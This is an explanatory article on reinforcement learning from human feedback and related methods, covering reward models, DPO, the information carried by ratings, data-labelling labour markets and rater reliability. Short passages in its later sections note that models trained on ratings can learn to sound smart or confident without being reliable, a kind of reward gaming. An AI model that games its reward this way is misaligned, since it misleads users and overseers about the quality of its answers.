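# Human feedback in the training of language models, and whether it limits their intelligence

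## What is human feedback, and what is it said to do to the intelligence of AI?

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is the guidance people give a system on how to behave, mostly by writing answers for it to imitate or by rating the answers it produces. The companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred.

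People shape language models at nearly every step of training, and some observers conclude that this must limit the models' intelligence. They may mean that the intelligence really belongs to the trainers, the people whose text, example answers or ratings go into the training. They may also mean that feedback makes models perform worse, or that a system trained by people can never exceed them. Telling these claims apart requires knowing what people supply and when. "Intelligence" here means ability across tasks such as translating, programming, writing proofs and explaining. Whether any understanding or experience lies behind that ability is a separate question.

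### One prompt through the stages of training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training changes its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, drawn from the web, books, code and documents. A model with only this training is called a base model.

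Base models contain a great deal of knowledge but are awkward to use. In Lambert's lecture, a base model completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The completion includes the right answer, but nothing in the model's training marks where an answer should stop.

When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, opens its chapter on the later stages of training with failures of this kind, and *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces them for a university course. The reply is quite reasonable as a guess about text, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises.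 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Before the later stages of training, everything the model has learned about the Moon comes from text written by people, most of whom had no idea that they were training anything.

Next, the base model learns to imitate answers written by people. A person writes a good answer to the prompt, called a demonstration (the one in Bunescu's *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent* begins "Some people went"), and developers train the model to predict that answer, token by token, whenever it meets that prompt. Sets of demonstrations are tiny beside the trillions of tokens used in the first stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues,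 2022), the paper that made the recipe standard, describes how OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors to produce InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. Some collections are larger. Aya, which O'Connor's course covers, includes 204,000 examples that 3,000 volunteers wrote in 65 languages. Because writing by hand is slow and expensive, developers also use templates to convert old datasets into questions and answers, and increasingly have language models draft the examples.

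In the next stage, people compare answers instead of writing them. Lambert's lecture gives two answers to the moon-landing prompt. One describes how the Apollo programme culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969. The other begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon." A rater, a trainer who judges a model's outputs, picks the better one, and that choice is called a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons at once by asking raters to rank four to nine answers; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

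People can't rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to do it. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would prefer. The chat model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that the demonstrations produced. This process is RLHF in the strict sense. For the reinforcement learning step, Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The raters had already given their judgments, and for the moon-landing prompt a rater may have said only that the second answer was better. InstructGPT's eventual answer, as Axios printed it, starts "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures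 of what they saw".

Developers have since added two substitutes for the human rater. One is AI feedback, in which a model does the rating, usually under written instructions. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in which the rating model receives an explanation of the task, a text and two summaries of it, then the words "Preferred Summary=", and whatever it writes next counts as its vote. The paper cites an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human raters. For the moon-landing prompt, people would supply only the instruction, perhaps "prefer the answer that a small child could follow". According to Lambert, much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI.

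An outcome reward goes further by replacing opinion with a check of the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. This doesn't work for the moon-landing prompt, because no test can certify that an explanation suits a six-year-old. But a test can score every attempt at a program that computes how long a spacecraft takes to circle the Moon. People supply only the problem and the means of checking it, and sometimes not even those.

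### From simulated robots to mixed training

Training AI on human feedback predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better of the two, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices while the robot learned from the reward model. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for. By Lambert's account, researchers first applied the idea to language models in 2019. InstructGPT followed in January 2022 and ChatGPT later that year, and the three-step recipe of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning became the template for the industry. Outcome rewards became prominent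 with reasoning models in 2024 and 2025.

By 2026, developers combine several training methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains separate specialist models, each by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning with rewards suited to its field, and combines them by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Its follow-up, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses well-established algorithms and concentrates on automated pipelines that generate checkable tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. It attributes essentially all of the observed gains to the scale, variety and checkability of this synthetic material. In Lambert's view, human preferences still matter but are no longer the industry's main focus. The plain statement that "these systems are trained by human raters" therefore fits InstructGPT much better than a model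 of 2026, and anyone who draws a conclusion about intelligence from it should say which systems they mean, and from which year.

### Three claims that stand or fall separately

The attribution claim is that the intelligence a human-trained system shows really belongs to its trainers. On this view, when a chatbot explains the moon landing well, the credit goes to the people who wrote about Apollo and the contractors who ranked the drafts, and the model merely passes their work along. The claim has an obvious appeal to anyone who knows how much hidden human labour goes into these systems.

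The performance claim is that human feedback makes a model less able than it would otherwise be. It started when Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called the loss an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. But even Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who argue at length against RLHF as a route to safe and ethical AI, grant that it has improved the performance of language models in various ways.

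The ceiling claim is that a system trained by people cannot become more able than those people. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, are among those who defend it, at least where human judgement supplies the reward.

These claims are easy to confuse, but disproving one does not disprove another. Suppose a model learns all its medicine from doctors' textbooks, demonstrations and ratings, then diagnoses better than any one doctor because no doctor has read everything the others wrote. A defender of the attribution claim could still insist that all the model's medical knowledge belongs to the doctors, but the ceiling claim would be false.

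Suppose that raters dislike long answers, so RLHF trains a model to skip the long working it needs for hard arithmetic. The performance claim is then true of that model, but it may still be better at arithmetic than all its raters. It is just as possible that feedback would raise a weak base model to exactly the level of its raters and no further. The ceiling claim would then be true and the performance claim false.

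In the field's most famous result, Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is strong evidence against the performance claim if ability means being useful to the person asking, but weaker evidence if it means knowing more or reasoning better. The raters were judging answers to customers' prompts, and a model can improve a great deal at those just by doing what the prompt asks. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike lean towards this reading in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), where they suggest that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, because it uses less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first stage.

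The same result doesn't test the ceiling claim, because the preference test compared models only with one another and never with the forty contractors. The 2% figure makes it hard to credit the raters with most of the model's ability, but the other 98% also came largely from text that people wrote. Probably no test score could settle the attribution claim on its own, since the disagreement is over who deserves credit for the score.

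### The trainer as author and the trainer as judge

Trainers can act as authors or judges, and the ceiling claim means something different for each role. Authors write text for the model to copy, such as web pages or contractors' demonstrations, while judges rate the model's output. The same people can do both, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

Applied to authors, the ceiling claim is that a model cannot write better than the people it imitates. A model that imitated one contractor perfectly would explain the moon landing exactly as well as that contractor does, mistakes included. The claim seems nearly self-evident for one author, but less so for a model that copies millions of authors who make different mistakes.

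When people judge a model's outputs, the limit would be what they can recognise, and people can often recognise what they cannot do. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a reason for learning from comparisons. They wanted a method for tasks where people can "only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it", such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. No contractor had to do a backflip or know how to program one. So the limit set by judges should generally be higher than the limit set by people who write examples, though it may still exist. If a rater can follow neither of two long proofs, their choice is little evidence of which is correct and may depend a good deal on which looks more impressive.

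The meaning of the ceiling claim also depends on what a rating is supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the wider public. The claim is clearest where ratings serve as evidence, because a rater can be wrong about a fact, such as how many astronauts landed, and the model can in principle be right. Where raters have authority, it is hard to see what surpassing them would mean, since a rater can hardly be wrong that she prefers the answer about the special rocket.

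## How does a person's choice between two answers change a model?

The rater who preferred the answer about a special rocket to the one about the Apollo programme supplied only that preference, with no facts about the Moon and no wording to copy. The choice changes a chat model in two steps. It first changes the reward model's scores, which then change how likely the chat model is to give each possible answer. Both steps use short equations, and the second has an exact solution, so researchers can calculate how much feedback should change a model.

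### From choices to scores

Developers don't treat a single choice as proof that one answer is better, because raters make mistakes and have different tastes. They assume instead that every answer has a hidden quality score, called its reward, and that raters pick the higher-scoring answer more reliably as the gap between the scores widens. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a version that comes to this for two answers A and B:

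$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the rewards gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing. The formula also assumes that each answer has the same reward for every rater. If half the raters love the rocket answer and half find it babyish, the best-fitting gap is zero, as it would be if none of them had a preference.

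Since nobody can observe these rewards, developers train the reward model to estimate them. It starts as a language model whose last layer, which would normally produce probabilities for the next token, gives way to one that produces a single number. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives the Apollo answer a 1 and the rocket answer a 0, it assigns a 27% chance to the rater's choice, the rocket answer, and the loss is 1.31. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 73% and the loss 0.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a larger adjustment when the model had given that choice a lower chance. Because one network produces all the scores, the adjustment also affects prompts that no rater has seen. For example, raising the rocket answer's score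 may also raise the score of a plainly worded answer about volcanoes.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned its examples too closely to do well on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss. In tests, their reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70%.

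### Reward, minus a price for drifting

In the second step, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ gives to a prompt $x$. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, usually the one that developers trained on demonstrations. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over the model's own answers. An answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start adds a penalty of β × log 20, or about 3β, each time the model gives it.

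Without the penalty, the model with the highest average score would be one that gives the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that it would happen even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly, because any probability left on the second-best answer would lower the average.

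With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 100% again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no model can do better than $\pi^*$. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and $\pi^*$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

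For example, suppose the starting model has only two answers to the moon-landing prompt. It gives the good one, about the rocket, 5% of the time and the bad one, about the Apollo programme, 95% of the time. If the reward gap is 2 and β is 0.5, the odds of the good answer rise by a factor of $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55. That takes them from 5:95 to about 273:95, so the model now gives the good answer about 74% of the time.

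The model stops at 74% because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. In this example, the bad answer scores 0 and the good one scores 2. The starting model gets an average reward of 0.1 with no penalty. A model that always gave the good answer would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.5, for a net score of 0.5. At 74%, the reward is 1.48 and the penalty is 0.83, for a net score of 0.65, which is the highest possible for any mix of the two answers.

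The result depends heavily on β and on where the good answer starts. With the gap still at 2:

| Good answer's starting share | β = 1 (odds × 7.4) | β = 0.5 (odds × 55) | β = 0.25 (odds × 2,981) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

A developer could get the same mixture without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues point out that discarding unwanted answers from the original model also approaches the target. In the example, a filter that kept every rocket answer and discarded 98% of the Apollo answers would leave 74% rocket answers, but it would need about 15 drafts for each one kept. On this account, feedback spares the user that sorting by changing how often the model gives the answers it can already produce, without adding new ones.

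The equations do not include the rater's own writing ability. If the 5% answer is better than anything the rater could have written, and the rater recognises that, it still rises to 74%. But if raters favoured the bad answer by the same gap, the good one would fall from 5% to about 0.1%, and a model that could explain the moon landing to a child would almost never do so.

### Direct preference optimisation

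Rafailov and colleagues realised that they could run the solution backwards. If the best model comes from multiplying starting probabilities by exp(reward/β), then the change in an answer's probability reveals its reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives

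$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has the same objective as RLHF, but the chat model learns directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Suppose raters choose the rocket answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If there are enough comparisons to establish that figure and β is 0.5, DPO ends up raising the odds of the rocket answer 55-fold, which again brings its probability to 74%.

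Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a dialogue.

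DPO and reinforcement learning aim for the same result but learn from different sets of answers. Standard DPO uses a fixed collection, ideally written by the starting model. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes, so an answer too rare to appear in the first batch may appear in a later one.

### How rare behaviour can become common

If the worked example is repeated in rounds, each starting from the latest model, an answer with an initial probability of one in a million reaches 0.3% after two rounds, 14% after three and 90% after four. The probability keeps rising because the penalty is reset each round to measure distance from the latest model. If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, with β at 0.5, the answer would not rise above 0.005% however long training went on. Four rounds with β at 0.5 and a reset penalty have the same optimum as one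 round with β at 0.125.

The penalties used in practice can be very weak. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, at which a reward gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. (Their final models were also trained to predict ordinary text, which the simple formula leaves out.) When the penalty is this weak, how far a model drifts probably depends less on it than on how long training lasts and which answers happen to come up.

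Equations from evolutionary biology describe the journey. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares learning by very small updates to replicator dynamics, a model of competing populations, and sums up the rule as "Grow what is above average". A behaviour's share of the model's output grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a close relative for ordinary gradient training:

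$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

The left side is how fast the raw score behind behaviour $i$ rises, $w_i$ is the behaviour's current share, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. The extra factor $w_i$ slows the growth of rare behaviours. If two behaviours have the same advantage over a single rival, but one starts at 5% of the output and the other at 0.1%, the rarer one takes 2.3 times as long to reach half of the output under the replicator equation, and about 41 times as long under ordinary gradient training.

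Both equations describe averages, but in a real training run the model learns only from the answers it samples. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance on one particular prompt would probably never have appeared, but a habit with the same chance on every prompt, such as checking a sum before stating it, would have appeared about 256 times. This may be part of why diverse training matters so much in *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of how models might come to reason about their own reward. In that toy model, a behaviour that starts out very rare can still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough, and rarer behaviours need more diversity.

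Chance and the model's starting habits also matter more than the exact solution suggests. If two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, the formula for $\pi^*$ keeps them in their original proportion. But *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which training strengthens whichever way the model already favours. The finished model may therefore typically do something that the original did once in a million attempts, so "reweighting" describes each step accurately but is slightly misleading for the whole process. Still, the model must have done it at least once for training to reward it.

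### How much information the comparisons carry

The number of possible rankings limits how much information raters can give the model. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, where a bit is the information in a single fair coin toss. The ranking gives results for 36 pairs but carries less than 36 bits, because many of those results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

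InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine answers. The rankings would hold about 613,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, if every prompt had nine answers, and 19 kilobytes if every prompt had four. Raters could also declare ties, which raises the maximum to 94 kilobytes, though the developers dropped tied pairs before training. The answers take up far more space, but a model wrote them.

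The contractors' demonstrations supplied a little more, roughly 600,000 tokens in total. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts that contractors had written and 88 for customers' prompts.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the base model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about one bit from each token of text, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates about three bits for most of training. By these estimates, GPT-3 could have learned between 38 and 113 gigabytes of information in the first stage of training. Even the lower figure is about 400,000 times the maximum for the rankings.

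The model's knowledge therefore cannot come from the ratings. Seventy-seven kilobytes is about 13,000 words of plain English, far too little to hold a language, let alone history and chemistry. This refutes the version of the attribution claim that credits the raters with the system's intelligence. It doesn't refute the version that credits the people who wrote the training text, because the 300 billion tokens were also overwhelmingly human writing. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the mixture, and the rest was pages collected by following links, two collections of books, and Wikipedia.

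### Why a few bits can still matter

Later research has applied the same accounting to reinforcement learning, in which each episode is one attempt at a prompt followed by one score. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the usual algorithms learn only about one bit per episode, however long the answer is. Each update multiplies a direction, determined by the answer the model wrote, by a single number for how much the score differed from the average. Only that number carries information about what earns reward. A training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each can therefore learn at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, from the scores. The argument may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those in which a system also learns to predict its surroundings.

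Another limit of RLHF is that the reward model can provide no more information about the raters' choices than their comparisons contained, no matter how many answers it scores.

The amount of information a judgment provides also depends on how often the model succeeds. According to *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, a pass-or-fail score conveys the most information, one bit, when the chance of passing is 50%. At a 5% chance the average is 0.29 bits, and at 0.1% it is about 0.01, because nearly every attempt fails as expected. A demonstration conveys more when the model is less likely to succeed, so showing it a correct answer to which it gave a 0.1% chance conveys about 10 bits. Developers therefore have good reason to begin with demonstrations and leave comparisons until the model gives some decent answers.

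However, the number of bits is a poor measure of their value. Toby Ord, who wrote the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises this objection to his own argument. He calculates that training on very long tasks may provide about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as the first stage. But he notes that it is nearly always worth knowing whether a task succeeded, and rarely worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

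Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained 13 new numbers, 26 bytes in all, using a reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also lists a score of 88% for the same model before this training, and the researchers note that the original training text for this family of models may have included similar problems. But across six mathematics tests, a 13-number change raised the average score from 40% to 50%, while retraining the whole model raised it to 55%. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for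 Large Language Models*, similarly found that the single strongest component of the change in a model's parameters accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

Twenty-six bytes is too little to hold the knowledge needed for arithmetic, so nearly all the skill must already have been in the model, and the training changed how readily the model used it. This is roughly what the reweighting formula predicts, although these experiments used outcome rewards, not human ratings.

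*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes an explanation for why so little information can change a model so much. Predicting text teaches a model about everything in the text, most of it irrelevant to any given task, while a reward concerns only success at the task. The post argues that because the few bits in a reward are "precisely targeted", they can move a strong base model a short distance in exactly the right direction, though they could never teach a language from scratch. The post, which its author labels speculative, sets aside the possibility that the reward measures the wrong thing, which is hard to rule out with human ratings. If raters favor confident-sounding answers, a few kilobytes of their choices are enough to pass that preference on to the model.

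## Who gives the feedback, and how reliable is it?

If a few kilobytes of choices can pass a bias on to a model, it matters who makes the choices and under what conditions. InstructGPT's raters were about forty contractors who compared answers. Raters in 2026 include lawyers, doctors and out-of-work screenwriters, and many of them both grade answers and write the criteria for a good one.

### What a rater does

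Fowler, a screenwriter, describes one such job in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026). For each task, Fowler read a user's message to a chatbot, such as "Am I lovable?", and the chatbot's reply, then graded the reply from 1 to 5 and typed a justification. Raters could discuss difficult cases on a daily video call, under a 22-year-old project manager who had just left university.

Raters also work from written guidelines, which can leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and its researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne points out that a rater could judge harm by company policy, by her own standards or by her community's. He suspects that such vague instructions are part of why raters disagree so often.

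Developers also check raters in different ways. OpenAI's researchers ranked some answers themselves and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for hiring. Anthropic's researchers let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number for very poor work. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set with stricter checks.

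In Coyne's terms, OpenAI wanted raters to extend the designers' judgment, so a designer who disagreed with a rater could overrule her. Anthropic treated ratings more like evidence, so overruling a rater could throw away something the designers had missed. Coyne's example of raters with authority is "jury learning", a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which the developer decides which groups, in what proportions, should determine whether a comment counts as toxic. Hiring only people who agree with the designers would defeat the purpose of this method.

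### From under $2 an hour to $400

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had outsourced labelling to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), a summary of his report, gives the take-home pay of the lowest-paid as $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The workers read and labelled graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and OpenAI used the labels to build a content filter for ChatGPT. This was human feedback only in a broad sense, since the workers weren't choosing between a model's answers.

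By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, nearly 300 times as much, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, attributes the change to disappointment with ordinary ratings. Chatbots trained on those ratings became very good at sounding smart but remained too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where a computer could check whether the code worked. To create something like that test for other kinds of work, AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer.

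A rubric for the moon-landing prompt might give a point for saying that the astronauts came home safely and take one away for any word a six-year-old wouldn't know. Dzieza found that some workers grade other people's rubrics, and some use the rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers. Others write the ideal answer, or explain every step they took to reach it, writing as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself. Clients often want rubrics only for prompts that their models get wrong, so workers must first invent such a prompt, called a "stumper". On some projects, teams of bankers or consultants spend days producing the emails, slides and forecasts of an imaginary company, and another team then looks for tasks within that company that a model fails.

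Mercor and Scale AI are two of the firms that organise this work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure doesn't show how many are working at any one time.

The advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. Mercor paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta, ended the project early, and then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. Projects also stop without warning. In an extract on the website Longreads, Fowler reports being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Dzieza says this turnover happens because a developer orders a batch of, say, chemistry tasks, pauses the project to test how the batch affects the model, and may then want only organic chemists, or no chemists at all.

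These conditions probably affect the data. Mercor's monitoring software tracks working time to the second, and workers told Dzieza that managers threatened to drop people who were slow. One retail expert's time limit for each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for prompts they couldn't answer, and asked another chatbot to make the results sound more human. The data companies forbid this and say they fight it constantly, but some feedback sold as human clearly comes from models, and nobody knows how much.

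*The Hidden World of Large-Model Data* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a cruder version of the problem. A 5-million-yuan contract passes through layers of subcontractors until the workers get 1.5 to 3 yuan (roughly 20 to 45 US cents) per item. The supplier labels the first 5% carefully and pads out the rest. Chinese developers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting those whose data brings no improvement. This is a much better check than monitoring software because it measures the data's effect on the model.

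Demand for the work was still growing in late 2026, despite Lambert's view that preferences are no longer the industry's main focus. In July, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026) reported that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build the underlying models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In late November, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that platforms were still recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa, 2026) reported that the company planned to open an office in Asia.

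*The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. That would be about $410 million in six months. If 30,000 people worked each week, they earned an average of about $525 a week, so the attorneys on $400 an hour must be rare or work very few hours.

However, Huxiu's *AI Data Companies on the Rampage* (2026) reports that developers are moving from buying labels to buying tasks, simulated workplaces and programs that check results. In July, Mercor bought a company that designs such environments, and Qiezi notes that some researchers expect these environments to replace part of human feedback. Experts can also run out of questions that the model gets wrong. A linguist who had been turning in three or four rubrics a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 he could barely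 manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on whatever obscure theory or language he asked about. His project ended soon afterwards.

### How often raters agree

The simplest test of reliability is to show two people the same pair of answers and see whether they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of contractors 77%. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. OpenAI had favoured contractors who agreed with its researchers, which partly explains the higher agreement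 among its contractors.

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that raters slip independently, each choosing correctly with probability $p$. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate can't distinguish mistakes from differences of taste. Agreement of 73% could mean that each rater picks the better answer with a probability $p$ of about 84%, and so is wrong about one time in six. The same rate would appear if raters made no mistakes but 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other.

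Agreement also depends on how close the answers are in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally careful raters agree 79% of the time when the reward gap between answers is 2, and 61% when it is 1. The 63% agreement at Anthropic could therefore be due to worse raters, closer pairs or looser instructions. Limited agreement also helps explain why InstructGPT's reward models predicted raters' choices only about 72% of the time, which is about as well as one rater predicts another's.

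### How often raters agree with themselves

The same person sometimes gives the same answer two different scores, which differences in taste between people can't explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of closely similar items that the same person had scored in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets that use a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their own pairs, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless people.

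One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer that people give without having an opinion. The greeting gives a rater little to judge, but the task still requires a number. Another rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive and the rater decided which on the spot. They examined 44 inconsistencies in which the prompt and answer were identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

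Wording also affected the harm scores. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and zero to much the same request in more technical language. Across PluriHarms pairs with equivalent meanings, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A one-sided difference like this can do more damage than inconsistency that scatters scores evenly in both directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

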